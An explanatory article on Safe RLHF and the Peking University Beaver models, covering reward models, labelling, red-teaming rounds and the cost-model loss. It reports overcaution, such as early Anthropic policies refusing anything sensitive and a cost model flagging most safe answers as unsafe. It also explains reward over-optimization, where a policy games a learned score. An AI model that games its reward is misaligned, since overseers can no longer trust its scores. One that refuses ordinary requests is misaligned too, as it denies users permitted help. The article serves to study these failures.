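# Safe RLHF and the Beaver models: three rounds of red-teaming, relabelling and cost-model retraining

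## What problem was Safe RLHF built to solve?

Safe RLHF is a procedure for training a language model to be helpful while keeping the harm in its answers below a limit. A team at Peking University released the first code in May 2023, posted a preprint that October and presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran the procedure three times in a row, starting from a small chat model called Alpaca-7B, and named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each time, they collected new human judgements of the latest model's answers and used those judgements to train new scoring models.

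Safe RLHF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a model that produces fluent text to give the answers people want. Two weaknesses of ordinary RLHF matter here. It usually combines helpfulness and safety into one score, and that score becomes less reliable the longer a model trains against it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In RLHF, the model being trained is called the policy. Developers give the policy a set of prompts and sample two or more answers to each. People then compare the answers in pairs and mark the one they prefer. This approach suits qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as rules, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training a Helpful and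 Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper on work at the AI company Anthropic.

The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $R(y,x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. If $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, the formula gives the probability of that outcome as

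$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(y_w,x)}}{e^{R(y_w,x)} + e^{R(y_l,x)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_w,x)-R(y_l,x))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the probabilities. The reward model can therefore rank answers, but no score on its scale separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

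In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy answers prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the tokens that led to better-than-expected scores more likely. To keep its steps small, PPO compares each token's probability before and after an update. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the same direction brings no gain.

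A second restraint applies to the whole course of training. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model, and penalize the policy for drifting away from it. Over a complete answer, the quantity to maximize is

$$R(y,x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Dai and colleagues renewed the reference model every round: Alpaca-7B played the part in round one, and the model from round one did so in round two. The penalty thus limits how far each round can move the policy. It sets no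 direct limit on the distance between Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3.

### Two aims in one score

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the law, and the other starts to lay out a plan. The plan is more helpful because it follows the instruction more completely, but the refusal is safer. A labeller who has to give a single overall preference must decide how much danger to accept for a more complete answer, and another labeller may decide differently. The reward model then fits whatever mixture of these judgements the labellers happened to make. Developers who want a different balance cannot tell from the reward score how the two aims were weighted, or adjust the weighting there.

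Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already met the problem. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, and found that a scoring model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting the other. They combined both sets in one model. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. They thought this happened because a flat refusal is easy to learn and is enough to score very well on a harmful prompt, whereas helpfulness takes much longer to learn. They trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which they considered a partial remedy.

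A single score may still work, despite this history. Bai and colleagues also found that larger scoring models handled both qualities better and depended much less on the proportions of the two kinds of data. The case for separate scores is probably stronger for small models, such as those in the Beaver experiments, which all have seven billion parameters.

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, already used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Dai and colleagues objected that such methods leave developers to weight the scores by hand. They proposed having people judge harm and helpfulness independently, training a cost model whose zero point separates safe from unsafe answers, and adjusting the weight on cost during training according to whether the policy exceeded the cost limit.

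### Why a learned score goes stale

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy produced. Reinforcement learning then pushes the new policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which soon become ones that are rare or absent in the reward model's training data. The reward model has to extrapolate to score these answers. Where its scores are too high, PPO will push the policy further towards the overrated answers and increase the error, because the score is PPO's only information about quality.

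Bai and colleagues showed the effect by splitting their comparison data in half and training a separate scoring model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The check probably understates the effect, since two models built from the same kind of data can make the same mistakes.

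Over-optimization, or reward hacking, means training against a learned score until the score keeps improving while true quality does not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies trained against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning followed

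$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - b \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/b - 1}$, and any movement beyond it makes the policy worse by the gold standard. More comparison data raised the gold score and reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

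The KL penalty was a weak defence against over-optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It worked much like stopping training early, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Besides using the penalty, Dai and colleagues compared versions of the policy saved at different training steps within each round, looking for one that had trained enough without being over-optimized. They judged these versions by human checks on a small test set and by learned scores.

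How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow. They proved the bound in a simplified model and found a close fit in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Because of the logarithm, adding data in bulk helps little, and doubling the comparisons extends the useful divergence by only about 0.7. However, the proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without any information about how good the answers are. Comparisons gathered from an already improved policy break that assumption, so the bound does not establish how much fresh data can add.

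### Collecting data again, and attacking the model

Anthropic addressed stale scores by collecting new comparisons from the improved policy. Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new scoring models and policies. To test whether the new data helped, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about a third from the original collection and the rest from improved models. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that the new data helped, because the amount of data and the training settings were the same for both policies. The test covered only helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether repeated collection also improves safety.

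Safety is also difficult because ordinary prompts rarely expose a model's worst behaviour. Red-teaming means writing prompts intended to make a model give harmful answers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers to red-team Anthropic's models in open-ended conversations, and released 38,961 attacks. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which produced comparison data as well as prompts. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, so the collection is narrower than its size suggests.

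The Peking University team drew on these attacks and other public safety data for its round-one prompts. However, a fixed collection becomes less useful as training proceeds. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) report in the *Safe RLHF* preprint that the models came to handle most of the public safety prompts. To keep the mix of prompts balanced, the researchers began red-teaming the latest model themselves in round two.

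### The Beaver project

By 2023, the companies with the most experience of repeated RLHF had published results but not everything needed to reproduce them. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that repeated data collection significantly improves a model, but notes that their data, models and training details were not fully open. Cost was another obstacle, with *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describing the repeated procedure as effective but expensive and time-consuming.

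The Peking University team presented Beaver partly as a remedy for this lack of access. On 20 May, the Chinese news report *国内首个可复现的RLHF基准,北大团队开源 PKU-Beaver(2)* (机器之心, 2023) announced the project as China's first reproducible RLHF benchmark. The team released a first batch of data and promised the weights and settings for every round, according to the report. It names Yaodong Yang and Yizhou Wang as advisers to the group, most of whom were students. The core members included Juntao Dai, Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun and Jiaming Ji, who share first authorship of the later paper. Dai and colleagues presented that paper at ICLR as a spotlight poster, a status given to a minority of accepted papers.

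Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, which is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers that a Stanford group had released. The Peking University team used its own reproduction of the model. Dai and colleagues say they chose Alpaca-7B because it had the basic abilities of a chat assistant at a size that made the full procedure practical, and because it produced both harmless and harmful answers, sometimes to the same prompt. In one example from the May 2023 report, a jewel thief asked how to avoid the police. Alpaca-7B recommended destroying the evidence and moving away, while an early Beaver model recommended confessing.

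A mix of safe and unsafe answers is useful for training because a cost model can learn directly from how the two differ when they are paired. It also leaves a lot of room for improvement, so gains over Alpaca-7B are weak evidence about how much the same procedure would improve a model that had already gone through careful safety training.

Each round has four steps. First, the team chooses the prompts. Before rounds two and three, its researchers also attack the latest model and add the prompts that succeeded. Second, the latest model produces three to six different answers to each prompt, and crowdworkers label them for harm and helpfulness. Third, the team uses these labels to train a new reward model and a new cost model. Fourth, reinforcement learning raises the average reward while holding the average cost under a limit, and the resulting policy supplies the answers for the next round.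 Dai and colleagues report that each round took about three weeks of labelling and quality control and 10 to 20 hours of training.

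## How were answers labelled for harm and helpfulness, and what data was released?

In the second step of each round, crowdworkers read questions paired with the latest model's answers and decided whether each pair was safe. They then ranked several answers to the same question, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. The team trained the cost model on the safety labels and harmlessness rankings, and the reward model on the helpfulness rankings.

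Dai and colleagues took this method from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a sibling project with many of the same members. *BeaverTails* includes the instructions its crowdworkers followed, and Dai and colleagues modelled their own guides on these.

### The safety label

A question-answer pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories: hate speech and offensive language; discrimination and stereotypes; violence and incitement; financial and property crime; privacy violations; drugs, weapons and banned substances; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexually explicit content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organized crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse.

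One exchange can fall into several categories. The categories work mainly as a checklist, since only the overall verdict is used to train the cost model. Ji and colleagues found that an answer with several flags was not necessarily more harmful than an answer with one, so counting flags would not have been a good measure of severity.

A question-answer pair can be labelled safe even if the question is harmful, because the crowdworkers judged whether the answer removed the risk. In one example from the instructions, a user writes that Jews control the global financial system. Answering "I agree!" makes the pair unsafe, but rebutting the claim can make it safe. If every answer to a harmful question were labelled unsafe, a refusal and a detailed crime plan would get the same label, and the cost model could learn little from red-team prompts.

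Automated filters of the time often missed this distinction. Ji and colleagues ran Google's toxicity scorer, the Perspective API, on combined questions and answers. It flagged some exchanges in which GPT-3.5's answer was harmless, apparently because the question contained explicit language.

An innocent question can also produce an unsafe question-answer pair. The instructions give the example of a user who asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 mg of salt and is told that it is, as long as they control their other intake. Factual errors count as unsafe only if they concern personal safety, law or morality, so an answer claiming that Ukraine elected its president on 6 January 2021 is wrong but counts as safe.

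Some of the labelling instructions reflect norms that other developers may not share. They classify encouraging people to join demonstrations under violence and incitement, treat strong opinions on current politics as unsafe, and advise caution even with accurate statistics about disadvantaged groups. A cost model trained on the resulting labels will learn these norms too. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their crowdworkers had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data.

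### The two rankings

In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, a flat refusal ranks below a reply that also offers guidance, objective facts or a legal explanation. This gives the cost model some training signal to score informative refusals better than the stock replies that Bai and colleagues had seen at Anthropic.

Crowdworkers judged helpfulness without regard to safety, law or morality, under the instruction that "what is important is to get the job done!" If a user asked for a plan to commit a crime, the more detailed and practical plan counted as more helpful. The reward model therefore learns to score such plans higher, and the limit on cost has to keep the policy from producing them.

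The helpfulness ranking also leaves out correctness. When two answers seemed about equally helpful, crowdworkers were supposed to choose the more persuasive, specific and credible one. A policy trained on this ranking could gain reward by sounding convincing when it is wrong. When Dai and colleagues later had GPT-4 compare the finished models, they told it to count accurate information as a factor in helpfulness, so the word meant something somewhat different in evaluation than in training.

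Crowdworkers could see the first-stage safety labels while ranking. If a label looked wrong, they could flag it for the research team to correct. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 3.

A ranking of $k$ answers yields $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so three answers give three comparisons and six give fifteen. Ranking reduces the labelling work, but the comparisons are not independent evidence, because misjudging one of six answers can affect five of the fifteen comparisons.

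### Who did the labelling, and at what cost

A Chinese annotation company, AIJet Data, recruited the crowdworkers. About 200 people took a test based on the research team's own answers, and the 70 who scored at least 90% joined the project. Dai and colleagues had considered international platforms such as Amazon MTurk but preferred a local partner they could meet in person and supervise more closely.

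The company's quality-control staff reviewed each finished batch before passing it to the researchers. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they sampled. It took two researchers to reject a batch.

According to Ji and colleagues, the researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks, when crowdworkers were still judging safety and ranking answers in a single pass. The researchers and crowdworkers disagreed about whether a harmless answer had to be correct, and about how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. Much of the early ranking data was unusable because it depended on unreliable safety labels.

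The researchers responded by splitting the work into two stages and replacing one broad question about harm with the 14 specific ones. Ji and colleagues say the change raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The new format probably accounts for only part of that rise, because the crowdworkers were also gaining experience and discussing difficult cases with the researchers almost daily.

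Labelling took roughly three weeks in each round, including one week of quality control. Dai and colleagues put the total annotation cost at about $70,000, compared with about $120,000 for training equipment. The three rounds produced roughly 95,000 comparisons, so each comparison cost about 74 cents to label, including both rankings and quality control.

Crowdworkers earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. Dai and colleagues describe this as 1.98 to 2.56 times the local average, but they seem to have meant the local minimum wage, because dividing by $3.55, the figure Ji and colleagues give for Beijing's minimum wage, produces the same ratios.

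### How far the labellers agreed

To test whether separate questions helped, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label the round-one answers again with a single overall preference. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the questions were separate. The researchers' approval rate for the labels also fell, from at least 90% with separate questions to below 80% with the overall preference.

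This is reasonable evidence for separating the questions, because both methods covered the same answers. The advantage is less clear in the larger BeaverTails collection, where Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. These rates are close to the rate for the combined preference in Dai and colleagues' test. The comparison is loose because the answers and conditions differed, but separate questions evidently do not guarantee high agreement.

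Crowdworkers agreed much more often on the BeaverTails safety label, at 81.68%. Guessing would give about 50% agreement on any of these tasks. People apparently find it easier to judge whether an answer is acceptable than which of two answers is less harmful. This is a reason to train the cost model on safety labels as well as rankings.

Disagreement between labellers limits the accuracy of any model fitted to their choices. Suppose that a share $q$ of labellers would prefer the first of two answers. Two labellers chosen at random agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. The best a model can do is predict the majority view, which matches a random labeller with probability $\max(q,1-q)$. If $A$ is the average agreement over all comparisons, the highest accuracy that any model can reach on single labels lies within

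$$A \;\le\; \text{highest accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is between 69% and 81% for helpfulness, between 67% and 79% for safety, and between 62% and 74% for the combined preference. The lower figure in each range applies if labellers are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on all the others. The upper figure applies if they are split to the same degree on every comparison.

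Dai and colleagues' three reward models matched held-out labels 76% to 78% of the time. A larger or better-trained network could not have done much better with the same labels.

Random disagreement between crowdworkers does limited damage, since fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to divided votes gives the two answers closer scores. Shared mistakes are more serious. If most crowdworkers prefer a confident but wrong answer, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and the agreement rate will still look good.

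The 90% standard for accepting batches seems hard to reconcile with these agreement rates. Two crowdworkers who each match the researchers on 90% of yes-or-no judgements must agree with each other on at least 80%. Agreement on the safety label is nearly 82%, but agreement on the rankings is well below 80%. The researchers probably approved any ranking they found defensible instead of ranking the answers afresh, which would fit Dai and colleagues' description of the figure as an "approval rate". If so, the batch checks are better evidence for the quality of the safety labels than for the ranking of two similar answers.

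Ji and colleagues gave 140 red-team prompts to four models and had human labellers, GPT-4 and a trained classifier judge the safety of the answers. The three disagreed more often about answers from the two Alpaca models than about those from the safer Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. Agreement on safety labels may therefore rise as a model becomes safer, even if the labelling does not improve.

### Four collections with similar names

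The team published several overlapping datasets, and two quite different ones share the name PKU-SafeRLHF. A "pair" can mean either a question with one answer or two answers to the same question, so the totals are easy to misread.

| Collection | Published | Size | Source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-round data | With the ICLR 2024 paper | About 95,000 comparisons | Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2 |
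| BeaverTails | 2023 | 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons | Alpaca-7B for the first 30,207 labels |
| Early PKU-SafeRLHF | 2023 | Over 300,000 examples by July | Alpaca-7B for a 10,000-example subset from round one |
| PKU-SafeRLHF 1.0 | June 2024 | 265,000 question-answer pairs | Models based on three generations of Llama |

Dai and colleagues placed the data used to develop the Beaver models in a supplementary archive with their code, evaluation prompts and results. They describe it as all the preference data from the three rounds.

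The 333,963 labels in BeaverTails cover only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, because on average more than three crowdworkers judged each one. This makes the labels more useful, since a majority verdict is more reliable than a single opinion. An earlier version had 30,207 pairs with one label each. Ji and colleagues took the prompts mostly from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, keeping only the first question of each conversation. The labels therefore give little information about harm that emerges over several turns.

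BeaverTails and the round-one data probably overlap heavily. Ji and colleagues trained a reward model and a cost model on the smaller version of BeaverTails, and Dai and colleagues trained one of each in round one. Both papers report 78.13% accuracy for the reward model and 95.62% for the cost model's safety classification. The datasets are unlikely to be identical because their numbers of prompts differ, but it would be worth checking for duplicates before combining them.

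In the project's documentation, Dai and colleagues describe how the early PKU-SafeRLHF release grew during 2023, from a first subset of 10,000 round-one examples to more than 300,000 examples that July. The expanded release was over three times the size of the data from the three rounds. Repeated labels, as in BeaverTails, could explain the difference.

### What changed in version 1.0

For the 2024 release, the team wrote new prompts, collected new answers and revised the labelling scheme. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes 44,600 prompts, 77.6% of them generated by language models. The number of harm categories rose from 14 to 19. The revised scheme added separate categories for national security, copyright, cybercrime and environmental damage, and removed the separate categories for self-harm, child abuse and controversial politics.

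Labellers also graded each unsafe pair by severity. Minor harm needs no outside intervention, and moderate harm requires a government or professional agency to step in. Severe harm targets groups and requires a national or international response, so the death of one person can count as moderate.

The definition of helpfulness also changed. The new instructions make accuracy the first criterion, whereas the BeaverTails instructions had told crowdworkers to ignore it. A reward model trained on both collections would learn from conflicting definitions.

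GPT-4 recommended labels for each question and answer, with an explanation, and 28 human annotators then made their own decisions. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, followed by human reviewers and the researchers. The team introduced this system because earlier manual labels had shown "significant deviations and inconsistencies even with extensive training" and human quality control had become a bottleneck.

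In the team's comparison of labels, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time and crowdworkers did so 83.8% of the time. The crowdworkers had seen GPT-4's recommendations, so their labels were not independent of GPT-4's. The team also compared crowdworkers only with other groups, not with each other, so the results cannot show how much agreement improved on the 69.00% and 66.53% that Dai and colleagues measured.

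Starting from the original Alpaca-7B, training on version 1.0 of the new data produced a model that beat one trained on BeaverTails in 81% of comparisons for helpfulness and 88% for harmlessness. The labels may explain only part of the improvement, since the new prompts were more varied and the team had filtered out garbled answers. Unclear or garbled answers were 32% less common than in BeaverTails.

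### Today's download and the missing million

Today's PKU-SafeRLHF download lacks the answers that Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2 gave for rounds two and three. Ji and colleagues generated the answers in version 1.0 with three other models, fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. AIMS's *PKU-SafeRLHF* entry in a Stanford catalogue of test results likewise describes the ratings as covering three Alpaca-family models. Some round-one answers may remain, since Alpaca-7B was one of the three, but they would have labels from the new scheme. Researchers who want to reproduce the Beaver models need the archive from the ICLR paper.

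The team also promised a much larger collection of up to one million human-labelled pairs. In mid-2024 the project's documentation still listed the full release as unfinished. PKU-Alignment lists these datasets on its *PKU-SafeRLHF* page, which includes no million-pair collection and shows no dataset updates after October 2024. The largest dataset on the page, from version 1.0, has 265,000 question-answer pairs that people and GPT-4 labelled together.

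## How does the cost model learn where harm begins?

Ranking two answers by harm shows which is worse, but not whether either is acceptable. Safe RLHF needs both facts because it limits average cost, which requires a scale where zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Dai and colleagues therefore combined the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels in one training loss.

### Why a ranking has no zero

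When a cost model is trained only on rankings, only the gap between two answers' scores affects the fit, as with the reward model. Scores of 2 and −1, 12 and 9, or −8 and −11 would therefore fit equally well. If the limit is zero, the first pair puts one answer over it, the second puts both over it, and the third puts neither over it.

There is also more than one unknown constant. Crowdworkers compared answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own constant $k(x)$:

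$$C'(y,x) = C(y,x) + k(x)$$

The costs $C'$ and $C$ give identical probabilities for every comparison in the data. A single network is unlikely to learn a completely separate constant for each prompt, but the rankings don't make its zero coincide with the point where harm begins. Averaging the cost over many prompts would then mix real differences in harm with arbitrary offsets.

The reward model doesn't need a meaningful zero, because its scores are only used to compare policies. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt raises every policy's average reward equally. A constant shift in cost wouldn't affect the comparison either if developers subtracted cost from reward at a fixed weight. But Safe RLHF adjusts that weight according to whether average cost is over the limit, so the cost model's zero matters.

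### The loss

Each record in the harm data contains a prompt $x$, two answers and their safety labels. The "winner" of a harm comparison, $y_w$, is the more harmful answer, and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. In Dai and colleagues' serial-killer example, the murder plan is judged both more helpful and more harmful than the other answer, so training raises both its reward and its cost.

The safety label becomes a sign $s$, which is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. Training adjusts the cost model to minimize

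$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_C = &-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\big)\right] \\
&-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\big)+\log \sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\big)\right] \\
&+\mu_C\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(y,x)^2\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training data. The top line is the pairwise term, which penalizes the model for failing to score the more harmful answer higher. The middle line contains two classification terms, which penalize scores on the wrong side of zero. The bottom line is a regularization term that discourages very large scores. Its strength, $\mu_C$, was zero in round one and 0.01 in rounds two and three.

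The classification terms are Bradley–Terry comparisons too. As Dai and colleagues explain, one can imagine a virtual answer $y_0$ to each prompt that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set $C(y_0,x)=0$. An unsafe answer is more harmful than $y_0$ and should win the comparison, with probability

$$P(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(y,x)-C(y_0,x)\big) = \sigma\big(C(y,x)\big)$$

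A safe answer should lose to $y_0$, with probability

$$P(y_0 \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(y_0,x)-C(y,x)\big) = \sigma\big(-C(y,x)\big)$$

Both expressions equal $\sigma(s\,C(y,x))$, and its negative logarithm gives the classification terms. Nobody has to write the virtual answer $y_0$, because the safety label gives the result of the comparison. Since $y_0$ has zero cost for every prompt, the cost model can no longer add an arbitrary constant to the costs for each prompt.

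### Two worked pairs

Take a mixed pair, meaning one unsafe answer and one safe answer to the same prompt. If the unsafe answer scores 2 and the safe one −1, the losses are:

| Term | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comparison | $-\log\sigma(2-(-1))$ | 0.049 |
| Label of the unsafe answer | $-\log\sigma(2)$ | 0.127 |
| Label of the safe answer | $-\log\sigma(1)$ | 0.313 |
| Total | | 0.489 |

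The safe answer contributes most to the loss because its score is closest to the boundary, and training will push that score further down. Adding three points to both scores would make them 5 and 2. The comparison loss would stay at 0.049, but the loss for the safe answer would rise to 2.127 and the total to 2.18. The classification terms thus penalize a shift that leaves the comparison loss unchanged. The regularization used in the later rounds would add about 0.025 to the loss for the original scores.

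In a dual-unsafe pair, both answers have the sign +1. If the worse answer scores 3 and the other 1, the comparison costs 0.127 and the two labels cost 0.049 and 0.313. The total is again 0.489, but two terms now conflict over the less harmful answer. The comparison pushes its score down, away from the worse answer's, while the label pushes it up, away from zero. Leaving regularization aside and holding the worse answer's score fixed, the two forces balance when

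$$\sigma(C_l-C_w)=\sigma(-C_l), \quad\text{so}\quad C_l = \tfrac{1}{2}C_w$$

The less harmful answer's cost would settle at half that of the worse one, still above zero. The cost model can therefore learn to score a vague crime plan as less harmful than a detailed one while scoring both as unsafe. This pushes the policy toward less harmful answers even on prompts where all its answers are still unsafe.

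### Can the ranking push safe answers over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because a set of $k$ answers has only $k$ safety labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. In their example, a very safe answer scores −0.9 and a slightly riskier one is also labelled safe. They calculate that with about five answers, the comparisons would push the riskier answer's score to +0.1, on the unsafe side.

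Their calculation counts each label once per answer, but the Safe RLHF loss counts it in every pair that includes the answer, so each comparison has two classification terms however many answers there are. If both answers are labelled safe and the safer one scores −0.9, this loss is lowest when the riskier one scores −0.45. Adding more safe answers with negative scores would not raise the riskier answer's score above zero.

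The objection is stronger against the earlier loss in *BeaverTails*. The formula from Ji and colleagues averages the label loss over single answers instead of adding the losses for both answers in a pair. Taken literally, this halves the weight of the labels, and the riskier answer would settle at about +0.1. Even then, the example depends on holding the safer answer at −0.9, but training would actually push it lower and leave more room below zero.

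Another of Pandit and colleagues' examples shows why the meaning of "winner" matters. They report a loss of 12.2 when a safe answer scores −0.92 and an unsafe one scores 2.61, and conclude that the loss penalizes a model that is already correct. However, they entered the safe answer as the winner, and the same scores give a loss of about 0.44 when the more harmful answer is the winner.

Pandit and colleagues ran a Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, and it classed only 94 as safe. Human experts confirmed that at least 714 were safe. One answer the model classed as unsafe told a novelist that a character cannot realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. Pandit and colleagues think the model reacts to alarming words instead of the meaning of the whole answer.

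This is evidence that the learned boundary can be badly misplaced on new prompts, but it doesn't show that the ranking term is responsible. A cost model trained largely on red-team prompts could learn from the labels alone to associate such words with harm. The result also contrasts sharply with the 86% accuracy Dai and colleagues report for their unified cost model on held-out safety labels. Differences in the prompts and in how the teams ran the model may each explain part of that gap.

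### What the size of a cost means

A safety label indicates which side of zero an answer's cost should be on, but not how far from zero. The distance matters because Safe RLHF limits average cost. Suppose a policy gives 90 safe answers that each score −2 and 10 unsafe ones. If the unsafe answers each score 4, the average is −1.4 and the policy meets a limit of zero. If they each score 20, the average is 0.2 and the policy exceeds the limit. Both sets of scores fit every safety label and can also fit every ranking.

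In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that Bradley–Terry cost models tend to make the dangerous error of underestimating costs. They study agents that take many actions in sequence, where one failure often leads to others. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle is likely to stay in a hazardous position. The distribution of true costs therefore has a long tail of very bad outcomes, while the distribution of learned costs is more symmetric and has too low an average.

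Li and colleagues replace the loss for unsafe examples, $-\log\sigma(C)$, with $-\log\sigma(C-\delta)$, where $\delta > 0$. An unsafe example's loss is then low only if its score is above $\delta$, not just above zero. They prove that the new loss gives unsafe examples higher costs than the original throughout training, if both start from the same scores and use the same learning rate.

The argument about chains of failures fits a robot better than the Beaver models, which answered one prompt at a time and received one cost for each answer. It is therefore unclear whether the Beaver cost models understated average harm. The uncertainty about scale does apply to these cost models, because the crowdworkers never said how much worse one answer was than another.

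### The network

Dai and colleagues built each cost model from LLaMA-7B. They replaced the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into scores for possible next tokens, with a new layer that outputs a single number. The new layer started with random weights, and the rest of the network started with LLaMA's.

The network reads the prompt and answer together. It can produce a score at every token, but only the last one is used as the cost. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the documentation for the released unified cost model, gives an example where the assistant replies to "hello" by offering help. The final score is −7.66, well on the safe side, while scores at earlier tokens range from 0.83 to −5.78. Training fits only the final score, so the earlier ones don't reliably show which words are harmful.

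Dai and colleagues trained for two passes through the data, with inputs of up to 512 tokens. They chose among training runs by accuracy on a reserved test set and generally considered anything above 75% acceptable. They found that different training settings made little difference once the data was fixed.

The reward model was a separate network of the same size, with the same starting weights and training settings. It learned from helpfulness rankings of the same answers, using the loss

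$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(y_w,x)-R(y_l,x)\big)\right] + \mu_R\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(y,x)^2\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the more helpful answer, and there are no classification terms. The regularization strength $\mu_R$ was also zero in round one and 0.01 afterwards.

The sources differ on which weights the cost model started from. Ji and colleagues say their reward and cost models began as Alpaca-7B, but PKU-Alignment lists both LLaMA and Alpaca as starting points for the unified cost model. Checking the released code would help anyone reproducing the models.

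### Testing the design without labels or rankings

To test the classification terms, Dai and colleagues trained a model on the round-one harmlessness rankings alone. On the test set, it predicted 69.5% of preferences and 55.4% of safety labels correctly. The full round-one cost model reached 74.47% and 95.62%.

The 55.4% figure is only slightly better than the result of calling every answer unsafe. That would have scored about 51%, the share of unsafe answers in the round-one comparisons, counting an answer each time it appeared. The model's zero is arbitrary, but no other threshold would have separated safe and unsafe answers well either, since Dai and colleagues' plots show both spread over much the same range of costs.

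The mix of pairs helps explain the overlap. Only about 15% of the round-one comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. In the rest, both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and ranking them could not show which.

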